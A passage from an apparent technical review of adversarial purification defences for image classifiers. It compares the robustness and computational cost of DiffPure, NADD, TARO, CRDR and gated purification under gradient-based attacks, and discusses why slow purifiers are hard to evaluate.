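For larger images, Räber and colleagues timed the models on 100 ImageNet photographs, using an RTX 3090. The ResNet classifier took 0.5 seconds and the compression model CRDR took 1.5 seconds, so the defended system took four times as long as the classifier alone. A diffusion purifier took over 60 minutes, more than 7,200 times as long as the classifier.

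A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. CRDR and the classifier together averaged 20 milliseconds per image, which would fit within that limit. The diffusion purifier averaged more than 36 seconds per image. These times are averaged over a batch, though, and a frame processed on its own may take longer.

### Adding noise and removing it again

DiffPure, the 2022 purifier by Nie and colleagues, adds noise to the submitted image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noisy image is

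x + δ + σ · (standard normal noise),

where σ is the noise level. The perturbation keeps its size while the noise grows, so it becomes harder to detect. For a single image, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the noisy clean version and the noisy attacked version is

‖δ‖² / (2σ²).

A perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of up to 1.74. With noise of σ = 0.25, the divergence between the clean and perturbed versions is about 24 nats, so they are still easy to tell apart. With σ = 1 it is only 1.5 nats, but the noise's standard deviation then equals the whole range from black to white.

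Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images converge as the noise increases, but this does not guarantee that the purified image keeps its class. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call the loss of the true class a purification error and illustrate it with data that cluster around 1 and −1. Suppose each cluster is a class, and the denoiser returns every noisy value to the cluster on its side of zero. Even without an attack, the noise then pushes a value of 1 below zero, and so into the wrong class, 2.3% of the time at σ = 0.5, 16% at σ = 1 and 31% at σ = 2.

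### DiffPure under stronger attacks

Computing exact gradients through DiffPure's many steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues approximated them with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the denoising process. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that this approximation can overstate robustness. Their attack instead computes gradients through a surrogate process, the same denoising done in fewer, longer steps.

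Lee and Kim also proposed GNSP, the eight-round purifier from the CMAP comparison. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and didn't design a new attack for it.

The table compares these purifiers with NADD, the newer purifier by Nguyen and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. All use a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Nguyen and colleagues took the figures for the older defences from earlier papers. The last row shows one of the adversarially trained classifiers in their comparison.

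| Defence | Clean | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% | 81.5% |
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% | 82.3% (one round) |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% | – |

NADD beats adversarial training by almost eight points under AutoAttack but loses to it by more than six under PGD with EOT. These randomised purifiers kept more accuracy under AutoAttack than under a long PGD attack, although AutoAttack is usually the harder test.

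The lowest robust accuracy in each row is 59.5% for NADD and 63.4% for adversarial training. Under L2 perturbations of length 0.5, the purifiers score higher. The lower of each purifier's two scores under PGD and AutoAttack was 79.5% for DiffPure, 83.6% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 81.0% for NADD, compared with 78.8% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size.

DiffPure's bound has since dropped further, to 42.8% under the exact-gradient PGD attack in the MEFA tests. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) uses smooth, low-frequency changes, which are hard for denoisers to remove, and limits them by perceptual similarity instead of an Lp norm. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model to 0% on CIFAR-10. That figure cannot be compared directly with the L∞ results, because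 the attacker could make larger changes.

### NADD: more noise, with a pull towards the input

NADD adds much more noise than DiffPure, up to a level of 16 in its tests on CIFAR-10. To avoid losing the picture altogether, it pulls the reconstruction towards the submitted image while it removes the noise. Each step computes

next image = (1 − w) · (ordinary denoising step) + w · (submitted image + u).

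Here u is a random offset whose length is between two limits, so the target lies in a ring around the submitted image. The weight w shrinks as the noise decreases, and NADD sets it to zero below a chosen noise level.

The submitted image contains the perturbation, so this correction keeps putting the perturbation back. Nguyen and colleagues found that robust accuracy was close to zero when the correction ran to the end. They usually stopped it at a noise level of about 0.6, after which the diffusion model worked alone. The noise left at that point probably matters more for removing the perturbation than the initial noise level of 16. The random offset is too small to hide much of the perturbation, since its suggested maximum length is about 0.5 to 0.6 and the perturbation can be 1.74 long.

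Raising the initial noise nevertheless improved accuracy under attack. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that more noise helps in "deceiving white-box attacks" that depend on the diffusion model's estimates. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that NADD does not rely on gradient obfuscation. If the extra noise mainly makes the attacker's gradients less reliable, averaging them over more random draws should restore some of the attack's effectiveness.

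The tests of NADD are still better than most, because the purifier is short enough for the attack to use full gradients. On CIFAR-10, PGD ran for 200 steps with 20 random draws per step on 512 images. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed for the correction mechanism to future work.

On ImageNet at 4/255, they report 44.2% accuracy for NADD under AutoAttack and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training. They list DiffPure at 38.7% and Lee and Kim's purifier at 42.2%, also under AutoAttack, but Räber and colleagues give the same two figures as results under PGD. If Räber and colleagues are right, NADD's two-point lead over Lee and Kim's purifier comes from comparing results under different attacks. On CIFAR-10, changing only the attack from one to the other changed NADD's accuracy by almost 12 points.

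The adversarially trained classifiers in the ImageNet comparison kept 28% to 39% accuracy. The eleven RobustBench classifiers that Räber and colleagues tested without a purifier kept 58% to 71% under PGD at the same budget. These networks are generally larger, and PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the record.

### TARO: denoising at two noise levels

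TARO returns to the idea of a search, but uses a diffusion model to guide it and changes the image directly. In each round it adds a little noise to one copy of the current image and more noise to another, then denoises each copy in a single pass. The low-noise copy gives an estimate u_fine, which keeps detail but may also keep some of the perturbation. The high-noise copy gives a smoother estimate, u_coarse. TARO then moves the image towards

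target = u_coarse + γ · (u_fine − u_coarse).

With γ = 1, the target is the fine estimate. The main tests used γ = 1.4, which puts the target beyond that estimate. For example, if a pixel is 0.50 in the coarse estimate and 0.60 in the fine one, the target is 0.64. Wesego and Rooshenas found that moderate exaggeration helped, but at γ = 3 accuracy under L∞ attack fell from about 87% to 56%.

TARO treats the target as fixed while it updates the image, so it needs no backward pass. Twenty rounds with two noise levels take 40 network passes. In the main tests the defence also used 20 random samples, which brings the total to about 800 passes per image if each sample is a full purification.

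Under PGD with EOT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the version with three noise levels kept 88.6% accuracy. This is far above the other diffusion purifiers' results, but the attack used a single step to approximate the gradient through the whole purification. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full process on 128 images, the version with two noise levels kept 71.1%, about 17 points lower than under the approximate attack.

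NADD had the same 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 59.5% under a long PGD attack with full gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas do not report that second test for TARO.

A hybrid called TARO-2-AA adds a second network that has learned from generated attacks what perturbations look like. Its accuracy was 87.5% under the full AutoAttack test and 90.1% under DiffBreak. The DiffBreak figure comes from three trials of 64 images each and is close to the hybrid's clean accuracy of about 93%, so the attack had little effect. The hybrid may be robust to DiffBreak, or the attack may have received poor gradients. The fixed target could cause poor gradients, because code that blocks the target's gradient for the purifier can also block it for the attacker. Removing the fixed target lowered accuracy by only one or two points, but Wesego and Rooshenas tested this only with the one-step approximation.

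They were aware of the danger. When they repaired the missing gradients in CLIPure, AutoAttack reduced both of its variants to 0%.

### The timings side by side

The table gives the average time per image, which for several rows is the time for a batch divided by the batch size. The times come from different graphics cards, so only rows from the same card can be compared precisely.

| Purifier | Images | Graphics card | Time per image |
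|---|---|---|---|
| PuVAE | MNIST, 28×28 | TITAN V | 0.9 ms |
| Defense-GAN, 200 steps, 20 restarts | MNIST, 28×28 | TITAN V | 116 ms |
| TARO, two noise levels, 5 rounds | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | A100 | 11 ms |
| CRDR | ImageNet | RTX 3090 | 15 ms |
| Lee and Kim | ImageNet | RTX 3090 | over 36 s |
| NADD, 29 steps | ImageNet, 256×256 | H100 | 1.08 s |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | ImageNet, 256×256 | H100 | 4.13 s |
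| Lee and Kim, one round, 200 steps | ImageNet, 256×256 | H100 | 15.88 s |
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds, 620 steps | ImageNet, 256×256 | H100 | 46.98 s |

The H100 rows, all from Nguyen and colleagues, fit the cost model fairly well. Each denoising step took between 37 and 79 milliseconds, so most of the difference in total time comes from the number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues claim that NADD is 47 times faster than the previous best purifier, but their measurements give 43.5 times. NADD is less than four times faster than DiffPure.

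Faster sampling has narrowed the speed gap between diffusion and one-pass purifiers, but NADD still took about 70 times as long per image on an H100 as CRDR did on an RTX 3090, a much less powerful card.

TARO's inference time is for five rounds, but its main CIFAR-10 results used 20 rounds and 20 random samples. If time grows in proportion to the number of rounds and each sample requires a full purification, that configuration takes 80 times as long, or almost 0.9 seconds per 32×32 image.

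### Fewer steps, or a smaller space

A diffusion purifier can save time by adding and removing the noise in a VAE's compact code instead of in the pixels. For example, a VAE might turn a 256×256 colour image, which has 196,608 values, into a 32×32 grid with four numbers in each position. This code has 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image, so each denoising pass can take much less computation. The purifier also has to encode the image once and decode it once.

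An attacker can exploit the order of these steps, because the encoder processes the perturbed image before the purifier adds any noise. The noise therefore has to hide the resulting shift in the code instead of the original perturbation. The formula for the divergence still applies, with the length of the shift in place of ‖δ‖. If the encoder triples the length of a perturbation, the noise also has to triple to hide it equally well, which raises the risk of losing the true class.

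An attacker may not need gradients through the denoising. The attacks on image tokenizers worked by pushing the encoder's output far from its original value, and an attacker could try the same method on a latent diffusion purifier. Each step would take little compute because the encoder is a single network.

Another way to save time is distillation, which trains a network to do in one or a few passes what the diffusion model did in many. CMAP's consistency model is a generator of this kind, but CMAP loses the speed advantage because it searches its codes for 200 steps. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei et al., 2025) presents OSCP, which uses distillation to purify quickly. Räber and colleagues suggest that OSCP might make larger tests of diffusion purifiers possible, but note that Lei and colleagues had not released the trained weights.

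An ordinary diffusion model can also denoise an image in a single pass, usually with a blurrier result. In the DiffBreak test by Wesego and Rooshenas, one-step denoising had 0% accuracy, the same as the multi-step version of DiffPure, so the additional steps gave no protection against that attack. This result may not apply to a distilled purifier such as OSCP, which is trained differently, but evaluators can test a purifier with few steps using exact gradients.

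### Slow purifiers are slow to test

An attack has to run the purifier many times. With N steps, K random draws per step and a purifier that takes t seconds, a gradient attack on one image takes roughly

2 × N × K × t

seconds, if the backward pass takes as long as the forward pass. Nguyen and colleagues used 20 steps for PGD on ImageNet and 20 draws per step, which makes 400 gradient computations per image. The table estimates the cost of such an attack from their H100 timings, assuming that one card handles the images and draws one at a time.

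| Purifier | One image | 512 images |
|---|---|---|
| NADD | 14 minutes | 5 days |
| DiffPure | 55 minutes | 20 days |
| Lee and Kim, one round | 3.5 hours | 75 days |
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 10.4 hours | 223 days |

Processing several draws together would shorten these times, and checkpointing to save memory would lengthen them. The same calculation gives less than a second per image for CRDR, which is deterministic and so needs no repeated draws.

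Räber and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked a version of Lee and Kim's purifier shortened to only nine diffusion steps. They used 100 steps of PGD with EOT at 8/255. Two A100 cards took two days to attack 64 images, or 16 images per card per day. At that rate, one card would need more than eight years to attack the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set.

The first attack on the diffusion purifier used BPDA with a U-Net trained to imitate the purifier, as the attacks on the codecs had. It took about 2,000 GPU hours and did not lower accuracy, which was 69% on images attacked at 8/255 and 68% on clean ones. The diffusion model's output varied so much from run to run that the U-Net probably could not learn to imitate it.

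To reduce this computation, evaluators use fewer images, fewer attack steps or approximate gradients, each of which can make a purifier look more robust than it is or leave the result more to chance. The changes in DiffPure's reported robustness show how large the resulting errors can be. A high accuracy figure for a slow purifier therefore deserves less confidence than the same figure for a fast one, unless the evaluator has used correspondingly more computation for the attack. A determined attacker who needs only one working image can run the attack for ten hours.

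### CRDR and diffusion under similar attacks

Räber and colleagues conclude that CRDR is about as robust as diffusion purifiers with much less computation. On ImageNet at 4/255, they list accuracies under attack of 35.9% for CRDR, 38.7% for DiffPure and 42.2% for Lee and Kim's purifier. The CRDR figure comes from an attack with only ten steps. After 400 steps its accuracy was 19.2%, and the diffusion purifiers have no matching test. However, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 22% when the MEFA tests attacked it with exact gradients, so it may not be much more robust than CRDR.

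Their own attack on the nine-step diffusion purifier allows a somewhat closer comparison, because they also ran 100 steps of PGD against CRDR at 8/255. They started from 64 images that the diffusion system had labelled correctly, and it still labelled 28.1% of them correctly on average over the second half of the attack. Multiplying this by its clean accuracy of 70.7% gives an overall accuracy of 19.9%.

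CRDR kept 8.9% after 100 steps, less than half the diffusion result, though Räber and colleagues describe the diffusion result as only slightly higher. CRDR's figure is close to 20% only after ten steps. With 64 images, sampling error could shift the diffusion result by about eight points either way, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

The comparison also depends on how errors are counted. The diffusion purifier's output varies between runs, and only 14.1% of the 64 images were never misclassified during the attack. Counting a single wrong answer as a successful attack lowers overall accuracy to about 10%, close to CRDR's 8.9%. This stricter count suits a system that an attacker can try repeatedly until one submission works. If the system instead combines many random runs into one answer, the average is more suitable, but those runs multiply the inference time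 again.

### Purifying only the images that look suspicious

Since most inputs are clean, a system can save time by putting a quick detector, or gate, in front of a slow purifier. The gate sends suspicious images through the purifier and the rest straight to the classifier. If the gate takes a seconds, the purifier b seconds and the gate flags a share p of the images, the average extra time is

a + p · b.

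With a gate that takes 5 milliseconds and flags 5% of images, and a purifier that takes 1.08 seconds per image, as NADD does, the average time per image is 0.005 + 0.05 × 1.08 seconds, or about 59 milliseconds. That is 18 times faster than purifying everything. The gate also reduces the loss of accuracy on clean images. If purification lowers clean accuracy by 19 percentage points, as high-realism CRDR did with a ResNet-50, and the gate flags 5% of clean images regardless of how hard they are to classify, the loss falls to about one point.

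The gate then becomes the weak point, because an adversarial image it misses reaches the classifier unpurified. The detector in DSVDD-AE, for example, flagged only 11.1% of the images from an oblivious PGD attack, so as a gate it would have let the other 89% through.

An adaptive attacker can target the gate and the classifier together, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's detectors. The attacker then needs gradients only through those two fast components, not through the slow diffusion model. A gate can therefore make a slow purifier much faster to attack as well as faster to run.

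An evaluator has to test both routes through the system. Suppose 60 of 100 images are still classified correctly under the best attack when every input is purified, but an attacker can perturb 70 of the 100 so that they evade the gate and fool the bare classifier. The gated system's robust accuracy is then at most 30%, however good the purifier is.

An attacker may also just want to slow the system down. If they submit only images that trigger the gate, the purifier runs every time, and the average inference time rises from 59 milliseconds to more than a second. The operator then needs enough hardware for that load or has to let some flagged images wait.
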